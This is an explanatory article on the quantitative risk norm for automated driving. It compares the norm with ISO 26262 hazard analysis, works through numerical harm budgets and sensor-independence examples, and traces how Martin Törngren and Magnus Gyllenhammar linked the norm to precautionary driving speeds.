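# The quantitative risk norm for automated driving, and Martin Törngren's part in its development

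## The standard hazard analysis and why the authors found it unsuitable for self-driving

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task for a sustained period without a human driver acting. To argue that such a system is safe, its developers first need top-level safety requirements for the whole vehicle, called safety goals. For conventional cars, they get these from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic functions in road vehicles. The quantitative risk norm (QRN) is a proposal to replace that analysis for an ADS. Developers set limits on how often harm of each severity may occur, with a stricter limit for deaths than for light injuries, and derive the safety goals from those limits instead of from a list of hazards.

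Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) proposed the QRN in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, presented on 29 June 2020 at a workshop on the safety and security of intelligent vehicles. Fredrik Warg, Martin Skoglund and Anders Thorsén worked at the research institute RISE; Mattias Brännström and Magnus Gyllenhammar at Zenuity, a developer of driving software; Rolf Johansson at Autonomous Intelligent Driving; and Martin Sanfridson at Volvo Technology. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, funded the work through a project called ESPLANADE. The project ran from January 2017 to March 2020 with eleven partners, including Volvo Cars, the supplier Veoneer and KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, according to its final report, *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020). One of its initial questions was how to find the hazardous events that lead to distinct safety goals. Warg notes that the QRN made this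 question moot because it doesn't use hazardous events.

Martin Törngren, a professor at KTH, is not among the seven authors, and KTH's contact person in ESPLANADE was a colleague, De-Jiu Chen. Törngren's connection to the norm is mainly through Gyllenhammar, whose doctorate Törngren supervised with Jonas Fredriksson of Chalmers University of Technology. Gyllenhammar's thesis, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), uses the QRN to obtain requirements for the vehicle. Its defence at KTH was set for 12 March 2025. KTH's *Publications by Magnus Gyllenhammar* lists the 2020 paper under Warg's name and Törngren as co-author of other work. Later papers by Gyllenhammar and Törngren link the norm to driving decisions. Törngren had also co-written a 2015 workshop paper with Johansson on how to break down safety requirements for autonomous vehicles completely.

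### From a hazard to a safety goal

A HARA starts from one function of the vehicle, such as braking, and the ways it can malfunction. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by such a malfunction. The risk it poses depends largely on the driving situation, since weak brakes matter far less in an empty car park than on a busy road. The analysts therefore combine each hazard with driving situations, and each combination is called a hazardous event. They rate each event on severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often a vehicle meets the situation) and controllability (how likely the driver or others nearby are to avoid the harm).

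*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the classes from the 2011 edition of the standard. Warg and colleagues address the 2018 edition, which uses the same three factors.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
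| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people involved can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

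A lookup table then converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), one of four grades from A to D that set how rigorously developers must meet a requirement. A fifth result, "QM" for quality management, ranks below A and brings no special duties under the standard. If none of the three classes is zero, the sum of their numbers determines the result: ten gives D, nine C, eight B, seven A, and anything lower QM. Higher grades involve more work. For example, back-to-back tests comparing a software model with its code are "recommended" at A and B but "highly recommended" at C and D. Khastgir and colleagues remark that the cost of such work pulls the industry towards low ratings.

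One example is the full analysis of brakes published by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) consider a driver who brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h, in heavy traffic with a few pedestrians nearby, on a good road with moderate bends. The braking system fails and the driver can no longer control the car's speed. The car could hit another vehicle or a fixed object, possibly killing someone (S3). Hard braking of this kind occurs often (E4), and the driver can do little about the failure (C3). The three ratings add up to ten, so the event is ASIL D.

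Each hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. Insufficient deceleration, the milder form of the same failure, was also rated D, and the analysts merged the two into one safety goal, to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions. Exposure can change the ASIL considerably. In another of their examples, the stability control fails while the driver swerves and brakes hard at over 100 km/h. Severity and controllability again get the worst ratings, but drivers seldom perform this manoeuvre, so exposure is only E2 and the ASIL is B.

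The ratings are less consistent than the table suggests. The brake analysts could not agree whether to rate unintended propulsion C2 or C3. Khastgir and colleagues split twelve experts into three groups and asked them to rate a collision in which a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h hits a pedestrian or cyclist. In the second round, two groups arrived at ASIL C and the third at QM. Exposure ratings for this event varied more than severity or controllability ratings, although the organisers had expected everyone to rate exposure the same. The sample was small, but eight of the twelve experts had taken part in committee discussions on the standard.

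Disagreement among raters weakens HARA for any car. Self-driving adds a problem with controllability, because there is no longer a driver to catch a failure. Warg and colleagues cite this problem as already known, and their own four objections concern other parts of the procedure.

### The four objections

Completeness is the first and most important issue in the paper. Every later step of ISO 26262 depends on the safety goals, so the standard requires a written argument that the set of goals is complete, and a review of that argument with the highest degree of independence it defines. If the analysts overlook a situation, they may also miss a safety goal.

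For ordinary brakes, the list of situations is long but finite. Becker and colleagues used 201, built from six variables: speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. They could limit the list largely because a person was driving. They left out visibility because the brakes are already on in every listed situation. Elsewhere in the study they assumed a competent driver, because it was impractical to go through all the conditions that might lead someone to brake. An analysis of an ADS cannot rely on a driver in this way, because deciding when to brake, and for what, is part of the function being analysed. The function offered to the user is roughly "drive safely from point A to B". Warg and colleagues conclude that the number of relevant situations is virtually infinite unless the system has a very limited operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather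 and other conditions in which it is designed to operate.

Their next complaint is about exposure. For a car with a human driver, analysts can take exposure from statistics on how people use cars, and the function they are studying does not change those statistics. The quality of the brakes, for example, has little effect on how many pedestrians step into the road. But an ADS makes tactical decisions about speed, distance or lane before any emergency arises, and these change which situations the vehicle meets later. Much of its safety ought to come from staying out of dangerous situations. Analysts who set an exposure figure before the design exists therefore have to assume something about those decisions.

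The same dependence applies to the hazards themselves. In the paper's example, a fault in an electronic braking system limits the car's deceleration to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is clearly a hazard with a human driver, who expects stronger braking when pressing the pedal fully while approaching a pedestrian at high speed. The HARA has to establish how often drivers need much more than 4 m/s² to avoid an accident.

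Warg and colleagues argue that no fixed braking capacity is critical in that way for an ADS, as long as its tactical decisions take account of the capacity available at the moment. Simple mechanics supports this. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 72 km/h in 25 metres. If a fault reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres from the same speed. An ADS that detects the fault and slows to about 51 km/h in time can again stop in 25 metres.

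How often the car needs hard braking likewise depends on driving style. In the paper's hypothetical example, the ADS has a general instruction that braking harder than 3 m/s² is uncomfortable for passengers. A system that plans its driving around this limit will very rarely need much more than 4 m/s². An instruction unrelated to safety therefore changes the exposure on which a safety rating depends.

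The ISO table shows how the analysis becomes circular. Suppose a gentle driving style reduces the hard braking that Becker and colleagues rated E4 to a few times a year. Exposure falls to E2, and the goal for the brakes drops from D to B. The lower grade is justified only while the driving style stays gentle, but the driving style is part of the system whose safety requirements the HARA was supposed to produce. If someone later raises the comfort limit for a brisker ride, the rating becomes wrong even though the brakes haven't changed.

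Engineers can handle this circularity by assuming a driving style, making it a requirement and redoing the ratings, then repeating the process until the result settles. Warg and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Christian Neurohr and others, who refine the hazard analysis and the design in turn until they judge the risk tolerable. Warg and colleagues reply that it remains difficult to show that the set of scenarios is complete. The circularity makes a HARA for an ADS awkward and fragile, but the case for dropping the method relies on the difficulty of showing completeness.

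The authors' remaining objection, that a HARA can lead to overcautious design, is milder. A HARA fixes one frequency for each condition during development and applies it everywhere and always, but snow depends on the season, and pedestrians cross some streets far more often than others. An ADS could instead use data for the place and time at which it is driving. Because a single figure has to cover all places and times, the car may drive in July as if the road might be icy, which reduces its performance more than its safety.

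Warg and colleagues also reject writing the goals as rules of conduct, such as never exceeding the speed limit, to avoid these problems. Keeping to the limit would affect how safe people feel the vehicle is, but might not change how many accidents it has. It would also be hard to show that a set of such rules was complete or that obeying them produced safe driving.

### What the authors had tried before

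Two of the seven, Warg and Johansson, had earlier tried to fix problems with the HARA. In *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement*, Warg, Gassilewski and colleagues (2016) observed that ISO 26262 treats each function as separate and complete, and leaves everything in between to the driver. Without a driver, nobody handles what falls between the functions, so a specification that is too narrow is itself a danger, even if every component does what its designers intended.

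Their 2016 method addresses this by making the definition of the function an output of the hazard analysis, whereas the standard treats it as an input. The analysts start with a preliminary description of the function and two generic trees, one of driving situations and one of hazards, and combine branches from the two to get candidate hazardous events. Because the list can grow very long, they then classify the events to find the "dimensioning" ones, which are demanding enough to determine the requirements. If a function that meets those requirements looks too hard to build, they redefine the function and repeat the process until the set of hazardous events stops changing.

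Four years later, the 2020 paper rejects this method in one sentence, saying that it did not effectively solve the completeness of situations and that the attempt to define hazards at the level of tactical decisions "proved difficult". The first reason is understandable, because a set that stops changing from one round to the next may only mean that the analysts have run out of ideas. The second fits the braking example, where the same loss of capacity is dangerous or harmless depending on how the car drives. The paper gives no worked case of the failure, so readers have to trust the authors' account of their experience.

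### Where listing may still work

Warg and colleagues allow that methods like the 2016 one may be feasible for a simple function in a simple environment, but argue that they will not scale to more advanced systems. Their example is a truck that shields road workers on German motorways, for which Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues published a HARA in 2017, *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. The truck drives without human supervision, but only on the hard shoulder and across acceleration and deceleration lanes, at no more than 12 km/h, and it follows a leading vehicle at a distance of about 90 or 10 metres. The process was similar to the 2016 method, with repeated rounds of refinement.

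Most of the objections are much weaker for this vehicle. It doesn't choose its route, and its speed is fixed within narrow bounds, so the road works largely determine what it encounters. The analysts could give many situations the top exposure class because they arise at every deployment. They could also handle the dependence of ratings on design. At first, the goal of not crossing the hard-shoulder marking imposed high ASILs on perception, control logic and actuators. The team then added a separate goal that capped the steering angle, so that the truck could drift into the traffic lane only slowly and other drivers had a better chance to react. This changed the controllability rating, and after another round of analysis the lane-marking goal fell from ASIL D to B, while the steering-cap goal was rated ASIL D.

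The team had also made its task easier by shrinking the ODD. The truck was originally meant to use the right-hand traffic lane to get round obstacles, but the engineers dropped this because it was too challenging for the project's resources. Even so, Stolte and colleagues report that the contributors found it hard to take all relevant aspects into account and needed several rounds to reach a common result. The contributors identified one safety goal only in a later iteration, although it was closely tied to an earlier one. Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on expert knowledge alone can lead to missed scenarios and so to unsafe systems, and they expect conventional HARA to be of limited use for vehicles with more functions.

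That independently supports the completeness objection, and it comes from a team that was trying to make the standard method work. Stolte and colleagues thought better tools and more systematic methods for each step could extend it, whereas Warg and colleagues wanted to stop enumerating situations when setting safety goals. The evidence does not settle where the method stops working. Many possible systems fall between a truck at 12 km/h on a hard shoulder and a car that drives itself through a city, and the 2020 paper gives no speed, type of road or number of situations beyond which listing becomes impractical.

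## How the norm turns limits on harm into safety goals

### Consequence classes and incident types

In Warg and colleagues' method, the developer first divides consequences into levels of severity, called consequence classes. The paper's example has six classes, though developers may choose another number. Three cover injuries, including fatal ones, and three cover lesser events, such as dented bodywork after a light rear-end collision or careless driving that forces someone else into an emergency manoeuvre.

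Each class then gets its frequency limit, which holds for the whole ODD, wherever and whenever people use the system. The paper leaves the values of the limits open. Using several injury classes seems worthwhile. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026), which Törngren co-wrote, reports that using several injury levels improved safety in a simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian and a vehicle following behind.

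The next step is to sort every possible incident into incident types that don't overlap. Most types combine what the vehicle encounters, such as a car or a pedestrian, with a range of impact speeds. For near misses, the type specifies a distance and a relative speed instead.

Developers have some freedom in where they draw the lines between types, but they must be able to estimate the consequences of each type, and engineers must be able to use the distinction in their design. Separate types for hitting a pedestrian at 17 and at 19 km/h would probably be too fine, but a line at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed. A type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be useless because engineers could not turn it into a requirement on the sensors.

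The paper gives three example incident types for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. In a close pass, the vehicle comes within a metre of someone at more than 10 km/h but does not touch them. This is frightening and may make the person jump aside, so it counts towards the less severe classes. An impact below 10 km/h causes light or moderate injuries, while one at 10 to 70 km/h can also kill. Impacts above 70 km/h are not covered, so a complete set would need at least one more type.

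Finally, the developer estimates how each type's frequency splits among the classes and checks the sums. For every class, the contributions of all incident types must add up to less than the limit:

f(class, type 1) + f(class, type 2) + … + f(class, type n) < limit(class)

Each incident type, with the frequency it may not exceed, becomes one safety goal.

### A budget with invented numbers

The figures below are invented and cover only the two kinds of pedestrian impact. They are given in events per billion hours of driving, so 1,000 means 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

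| | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts below 10 km/h (1,000 in all) | 700 (70%) | 300 (30%) | 0 |
| Impacts at 10 to 70 km/h (200 in all) | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Total | 740 | 400 | 60 |
| Limit | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |

Only the limit on deaths is exceeded. Preventing more slow impacts would not help, because none of them is fatal in this example. If 30% of the faster impacts are fatal, their frequency has to fall below 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167 per billion hours (1.67 × 10⁻⁷ per hour). The safety goal is then to keep collisions with vulnerable road users at impact speeds of 10 to 70 km/h below that frequency. In a real budget, collisions with cars, trucks and fixed objects would use up part of the same limits, leaving less for collisions with pedestrians.

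The goal doesn't specify a driving situation or a particular malfunction. A safety goal from a HARA may specify a minimum braking capacity, or how quickly the system must deal with a fault. With the QRN, engineers work out such figures later, when they design a system to meet the goal, probably still by analysing scenarios. A manufacturer can therefore use one norm for a range of vehicles with different sensors and brakes, although the allowance for each incident type may differ between vehicles.

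The percentages need good evidence, which Warg and colleagues expect to come from research and national accident databases. But the percentages also depend on how the vehicle drives. Suppose 10% of impacts at 10 to 40 km/h are fatal and 50% of those at 40 to 70 km/h. If the 200 faster impacts are split equally between the two bands, 30% are fatal, as in the table. If three quarters are in the upper band, the share rises to 40% and deaths rise from 60 to 80, with the same number of impacts. An ADS that brakes later than human drivers could cause such a shift, and statistics from human crashes would not show it. This brings back a little of the circularity that Warg and colleagues criticised in the HARA. Narrower speed bands reduce the problem but give the developer more goals to verify.

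If each injury class is counted separately, a design change that turned light injuries into moderate ones would improve the total for light injuries. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting injuries that are "light or worse", "severe or worse" and fatal. The paper describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road.

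### Whether the list is complete

Warg and colleagues say that developers can make the classification complete by definition, so that every theoretically possible incident belongs to some type. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) explain in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* that the developer can do this by adding a category for all "other" events. This works for collisions and near misses because their categories don't depend on how the system is built. The developer must still specify the ODD well enough to know what the classification has to cover.

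This improves on a HARA, where overlooking a situation can leave a safety goal missing. With the QRN, a pedestrian collision violates an existing goal even if nobody foresaw how it would happen.

The "other" category makes the list logically complete, but the developer still has to show that its frequency is low enough. Suppose the budget reserves 5 of the 50 permitted deaths per billion hours for "other" events, an average of one death every 200 million hours. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) apply a standard statistical rule to test driving. Under that rule, supporting the limit with 95% confidence takes about three times that interval, or 600 million hours, of driving without a single such death.

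Analysis could replace some of that driving, but only for events that someone has thought of. The category also fails both of the paper's tests for a good incident type, since nobody can estimate the consequences of unspecified events or turn them into sensor requirements.

Gyllenhammar and his co-authors accept that rare events that have yet to happen will always leave some residual risk. They expect crash statistics and data on how often vehicles meet particular events to give a good bound on that risk. That seems reasonable for a falling tree or an animal running into the road, which human drivers encounter too. It is less convincing for mistakes that only an ADS would make, because those don't appear in the records of human crashes. Werling and colleagues, who still identify hazards scenario by scenario, write that no approach they know of can be said to find them all. The QRN guarantees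 a complete list of goals, but the developer can still overlook a way of violating one.

An ADS might brake so abruptly that two cars behind it collide, while its own vehicle is undamaged. The paper's classification includes such "induced" incidents, but Warg and colleagues concede that they may be harder to define. A developer would have to decide, for example, how much the ADS must have contributed to a crash between other vehicles for it to count.

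The researchers "so far surmise" that developers can treat an incident with more than two parties as the sum of several two-party incidents. This may underestimate the harm, because percentages from two-party crashes don't reflect the combined effect of several impacts. If a car hits the vehicle in front and a truck then hits the car from behind, the two impacts together may kill someone who would have survived either one alone. Developers also need a rule for counting a crash that kills one person and injures three. Werling and colleagues count an event at a given severity level if at least one person suffers an injury that severe or worse, but this gives a crash with ten deaths the same weight as a crash with one.

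### Who bears the permitted harm

The budget condition applies only to totals. Warg and colleagues give the example of a limit of 50 deaths per billion hours, where a developer could assign 49 to collisions with children and none to anyone else and still meet the condition. They write that this allocation would hardly be acceptable, even if total deaths were low compared with human driving and the only reason for it was that children were harder to avoid.

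Children may well be harder for an ADS to avoid. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), all eight pedestrian detectors tested missed children more often than adults, by 20.14 percentage points on average. The detectors were tested on images, so the results don't show how often a complete vehicle with several sensors would hit a child, but they make the paper's example more plausible.

A single type for all pedestrians would hide the problem, because the vehicle could meet its goal while most of the victims were children. Separate types would make the difference visible and allow a limit for each group. The paper gives no rule for choosing those limits. Allowing the same number of deaths in each group would work poorly if the vehicle passes far fewer children than adults, because each child would face a much higher risk. A fair allocation needs conditions beyond the sums, such as a maximum risk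 per encounter for every group.

### Why the authors prefer numbers to ASILs

An ASIL is a grade of rigour, so it doesn't translate directly into how often something may fail. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 doesn't state the risk acceptance criteria behind its ASILs or the numerical risk reduction they should achieve.

In an illustrative calculation by Werling and colleagues, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and one in ten collisions with it is fatal. To keep deaths from this cause to one per billion hours, the system can fail to react at most once in two million encounters. The ISO table nevertheless gives the hazard ASIL B, the second-lowest grade.

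Warg and colleagues have two further complaints about ASILs. The simpler one is that when engineers break a safety goal down into requirements for individual parts, those parts inherit its ASIL. In theory, thousands of software elements could inherit ASIL A from one goal, and the developer could still claim ASIL A for the whole. The standard relies on designs being simple enough for this not to matter, but Warg and colleagues doubt that an ADS is that simple.

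Suppose a goal allows 1,000 violations per billion hours, and any of 2,000 elements can violate it by failing. If each element fails 10 times per billion hours, its own rate is a hundredth of the limit, but together the elements cause about 20,000 violations, twenty times the limit. To meet the goal, the elements' failure rates must add up to no more than 1,000 per billion hours, which allows each element 0.5 failures if the limit is divided equally.

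Those rates are hard to get for software. Werling and colleagues point out that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. They therefore keep the ISO 26262 development rules for software faults and use statistics mainly for the performance of sensors and control. Warg and colleagues also allow evidence from such development rules within a numerical framework. But a developer who relies on this evidence still has to assign the software a failure rate to add to the budget, and the 2020 paper doesn't explain how.

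They also object to how ISO 26262 handles redundancy. The standard lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between redundant parts, which it calls decomposition. For instance, two ASIL B parts can together meet an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement alone. Sensors usually fail the second condition, because no camera or radar detects every pedestrian. Werling and colleagues conclude that each sensor channel must keep the original grade, however many backups it has. Warg and colleagues would instead combine the sensors' reliability figures, so that several sensors of modest reliability could together meet a very strict goal.

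In another invented example, a pedestrian appears in the vehicle's path once every ten hours, or 100 million times per billion hours. Each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at more than 10 km/h if both miss. With one sensor, there would be 100,000 such impacts per billion hours. If the two sensors fail independently, both miss once in a million encounters, which gives 100 impacts per billion hours, within the limit of 167 from the earlier budget.

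Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as dense fog, that blinds both. Each sensor still misses one pedestrian in 1,000, so testing them separately would show no change. But both now miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 encounters, and the vehicle hits roughly 10,000 people per billion hours, about 60 times the limit. A third sensor that is blind in the same fog would hardly reduce that number.

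The assumption of independence also determines how much testing a developer needs. Werling and colleagues consider three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, in a system that brakes when at least two sensors detect someone. They estimate each miss rate cautiously by adding one to the misses and two to the trials, giving 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system to show this would take around 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times the 1,000 trials used to test the sensors.

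Real sensors share causes of failure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based their testing argument on approximate independence, but noted that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Werling and colleagues add that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so they model such dependencies explicitly.

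The software that interprets the sensor data can also introduce dependence. Gottschalk and his co-authors trained neural networks of different designs on separate data to classify simple images. The networks' errors still had a correlation of about 0.60, where independent errors would have a correlation of zero. The fog example above corresponds to only about 0.1. At 0.60, two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss about six in 10,000, so the second would add little. Giving the networks different views of the same objects reduced the correlation, but not enough to provide the full benefit of independence. These were toy tasks, so the correlation in a car could differ, but the results show that developers have to measure independence and can't infer it from separate training.

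### One analysis in place of two

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as designed, such as when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. Warg and colleagues want a single budget for both, arguing that an ADS "can be defined as safe".

They contrast an automated driving system (ADS) with an automatic emergency brake. If a pedestrian is in front of the car and a heavy truck is close behind, braking may cause a collision with the truck, and not braking may cause one with the pedestrian. The brake's specified reaction can therefore be dangerous, so somebody has to analyse it separately. The maker of an ADS promises only that the vehicle will drive safely from A to B, not that it will react in a particular way. Any unsafe behaviour is then a departure from the intended function, and one analysis can cover it whatever the cause.

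This works well for the top-level goals. Werling and colleagues note that an ISO 26262 analysis covers potholes only if the function's description already requires the vehicle to respond to them, for example by slowing down. Under the QRN, an injury from hitting a pothole counts against the budget even without such a requirement.

But engineers cannot program "drive safely". They have to choose speeds, distances and reactions, and can choose badly or forget something. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 explicitly covers insufficiencies that stem from an incomplete or faulty specification. Calling the function safe only moves the work of finding these mistakes from the function's definition to its design. An ADS can also end up between a pedestrian and a truck. Unlike the emergency brake, it can slow down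 earlier to make this rarer, but that depends on good design rather than on the definition.

Better reasons for a shared budget are that an injury is just as bad when the sensor was working as designed, and that the two kinds of cause often occur together. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and interference from the surroundings to ISO 21448, but find that compound sensor failures frequently involve both. Werling and colleagues also use one framework, because they can seldom rule out any type of cause when their system acts dangerously, though they still use different methods within it for software faults and sensor limitations. Developers could also add quantification to the existing standards without replacing their hazard analyses, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation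 of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) does for ISO 21448.

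## How the norm was connected to driving decisions

In the 2020 paper, Warg and colleagues set limits on harm but leave it to the system's designers to decide how to drive within them. They expect the ADS to get data on the current place and time from its own sensors, roadside sensors, cloud services and stored statistics. More precise data lets it drive faster within the norm, provided the data is reliable enough for safety decisions.

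In 2021, Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström published a procedure called precautionary safety. Brännström had also co-written the 2020 paper. An ADS that follows the procedure limits its driving in advance, according to what might happen and how well it could respond. For example, it slows down beside a busy pavement because someone could step into the road.

### From the norm to a driving speed

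*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for collisions with pedestrians. Engineers first estimate the exposure time, which is the average driving time between pedestrians appearing on the road. They then simulate the vehicle's emergency braking from a given driving speed to find the probability of each impact speed. Dividing the exposure time by that probability gives the average time between impacts at that speed. If the result is shorter than the norm requires, the vehicle has to drive more slowly on that road.

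The norm in this example comes from Swedish national data on pedestrian injuries and an estimate of total hours driven. Its limits depend on impact speed. Krook and colleagues assume one pedestrian event per 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, one per 10,000 hours on urban roads at 70 km/h, and one per 10 million hours on highways at 100 km/h. Dividing these exposure times by the norm gives the largest share of events that may end in each kind of impact.

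| Impact speed | Norm: at most one impact per | Urban, 50 km/h | Urban, 70 km/h | Highway, 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1% | 10% | no limit |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1,000,000 hours | 0.1% | 1% | no limit |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10,000,000 hours | 0.01% | 0.1% | no limit |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100,000,000 hours | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Above 40 km/h | 1,000,000,000 hours | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

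Suppose an ADS drives at 60 km/h on the 70 km/h urban road, and 5% of pedestrian events at that speed lead to an impact at 10 to 20 km/h. One event every 10,000 hours then results in one such impact every 200,000 hours (10,000 ÷ 0.05). The norm allows at most one every 1,000,000 hours, so the ADS may not drive at 60 km/h there. To drive at 70 km/h, it would need braking good enough to reduce the share to 1%.

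A small change in speed can make a collision much less severe or prevent it. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 8 m/s², then, ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 70 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. From 60 km/h, the impact is at about 22 km/h, which the norm allows a hundred times as often as an impact at 42 km/h. From 50 km/h, the car stops in time.

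A vehicle that meets the hourly limits on every type of road also meets them overall, so checking each road separately is cautious. But the highway column shows a weakness of hourly limits. Pedestrians are so rare on highways that the car could hit every one of them at up to 30 km/h and still meet the norm. Above 40 km/h, the share of pedestrians it may hit is a thousand times higher than on the 70 km/h urban road. Someone who gets out of a broken-down car on a highway therefore has much less protection, unless the developer also limits the risk per encounter.

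The procedure also takes exposure as an input, although Warg and colleagues had criticised the HARA for doing so. In their 2025 safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that developers can collect exposure data independently of how they build the ADS. This works less well for pedestrians, who often judge an approaching car's speed before they cross, so a change in driving style may change how often they step out. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore also call for models of how other road users interact with the vehicle.

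### Starting from the requirement instead

The 2021 procedure needs a working collision-avoidance system to simulate. If the permitted speed is too low, engineers have to improve the system and simulate it again. Krook and colleagues propose working in the other direction with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check every behaviour a model allows. Two of the group worked at Zenseact, a driving-software company in Gothenburg.

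In their example, engineers would prove that the car never hits a pedestrian as long as three conditions hold. The sensors locate the pedestrian within a set tolerance, the planner requests full braking before a safe stop becomes impossible, and the brakes deliver the requested braking within a tolerance. If the norm permits an impact in 1% of events, the engineers divide that 1% among the sensors, planner and brakes, and each share is the allowed probability that the component breaks its condition. They can then test the sensors largely on recorded drives, which remain useful after the planner or brakes change.

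The paper sketches this with abstract models and assumes that a proof exists. The 1% also applies only to impacts below 10 km/h on the 50 km/h road. A broken condition could also lead to a much faster impact, and the allowance for impacts above 40 km/h on the same road is one in a million. Developers would need either far more reliable components or a separate proof, with looser conditions, that rules out only the fast impacts. Gyllenhammar and colleagues add that the worst-case assumptions in formal methods can make a vehicle needlessly slow, and that assuming other road users obey the rules can make it unsafe.

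### Limited data and missed pedestrians

So far the calculation has treated exposure and braking performance as known. Törngren's first paper on the subject, *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022), covers the case where developers have to estimate them. It uses statistical models of exposure to an adverse event and of failures in the perception system, which interprets the sensor data. Its method sets the driving speed from confidence limits on these estimates, so scarce data lead to a lower speed. As the fleet collects more data, the limits tighten and the permitted speed can rise.

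In an invented example, a fleet records ten pedestrian events in 100,000 hours, an average of one every 10,000 hours. With so few events, the true rate could be as high as one every 5,900 hours at 95% confidence. At that rate, at most 0.59% of events may end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h, compared with 1% if the average were certain. After 100 events in a million hours, the upper limit falls to one event every 8,500 hours, and the allowed share rises to 0.85%. The car may then drive somewhat faster, even though pedestrian events are just as frequent as before.

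Gyllenhammar and colleagues also want to use data from earlier versions of the ADS. This seems reasonable for exposure, but new perception software may fail in different places from the old, so developers would have to show that the old failure data still apply.

Slowing down compensates less for perception failures than for weak brakes, because a car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake at all. On the 70 km/h urban road, the norm allows an impact above 40 km/h in one event in 100,000, so the car can miss at most that share of pedestrians, unless some of them jump clear. The same limit would apply at 50 km/h, because the impact would still be above 40 km/h. Even for impacts below 40 km/h, the norm allows only one in 10,000.

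### When braking creates another risk

In a later poster, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos, Törngren and colleagues address the conflict between a pedestrian ahead and a vehicle behind, and treat driving speed and emergency response as one problem. Their method combines the vehicle's perception of its surroundings and data on its condition with statistics on hidden risks and how other road users might behave. It then estimates the probability of each harmful outcome and compares it with the norm. If an outcome is too likely, the ADS changes its speed or planned emergency response and repeats the calculation until both stop changing.

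Their account of risk has three factors:

frequency of a loss = frequency of the situation × chance of an adverse event in it × chance that the event leads to the loss

A loss here is an accident or near-accident. The second factor resembles exposure in a HARA. The third resembles controllability, but it now includes the ADS's own ability to avoid harm, so it still applies when there is no driver. Tactical decisions can change the first factor and can also make a collision less severe.

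In the poster's case study, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows the ADS. Without the following vehicle, the ADS could brake harder, avoid the pedestrian more effectively and meet the norm at a higher speed. By the earlier arithmetic, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can stop within 15 metres from up to 56 km/h. If the vehicle behind makes braking above 5 m/s² too risky, that speed falls to 44 km/h.

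Gyllenhammar and colleagues develop the same kind of case in their 2026 article on precautionary safety. Their framework constrains both tactical decisions and immediate manoeuvres, and it can check limits on accidents, injuries and deaths. They report a safety benefit from using several injury levels, which makes sense in this situation because a limit on collisions alone would count a dented bumper the same as a pedestrian's death and give the ADS no basis for choosing the less harmful collision.

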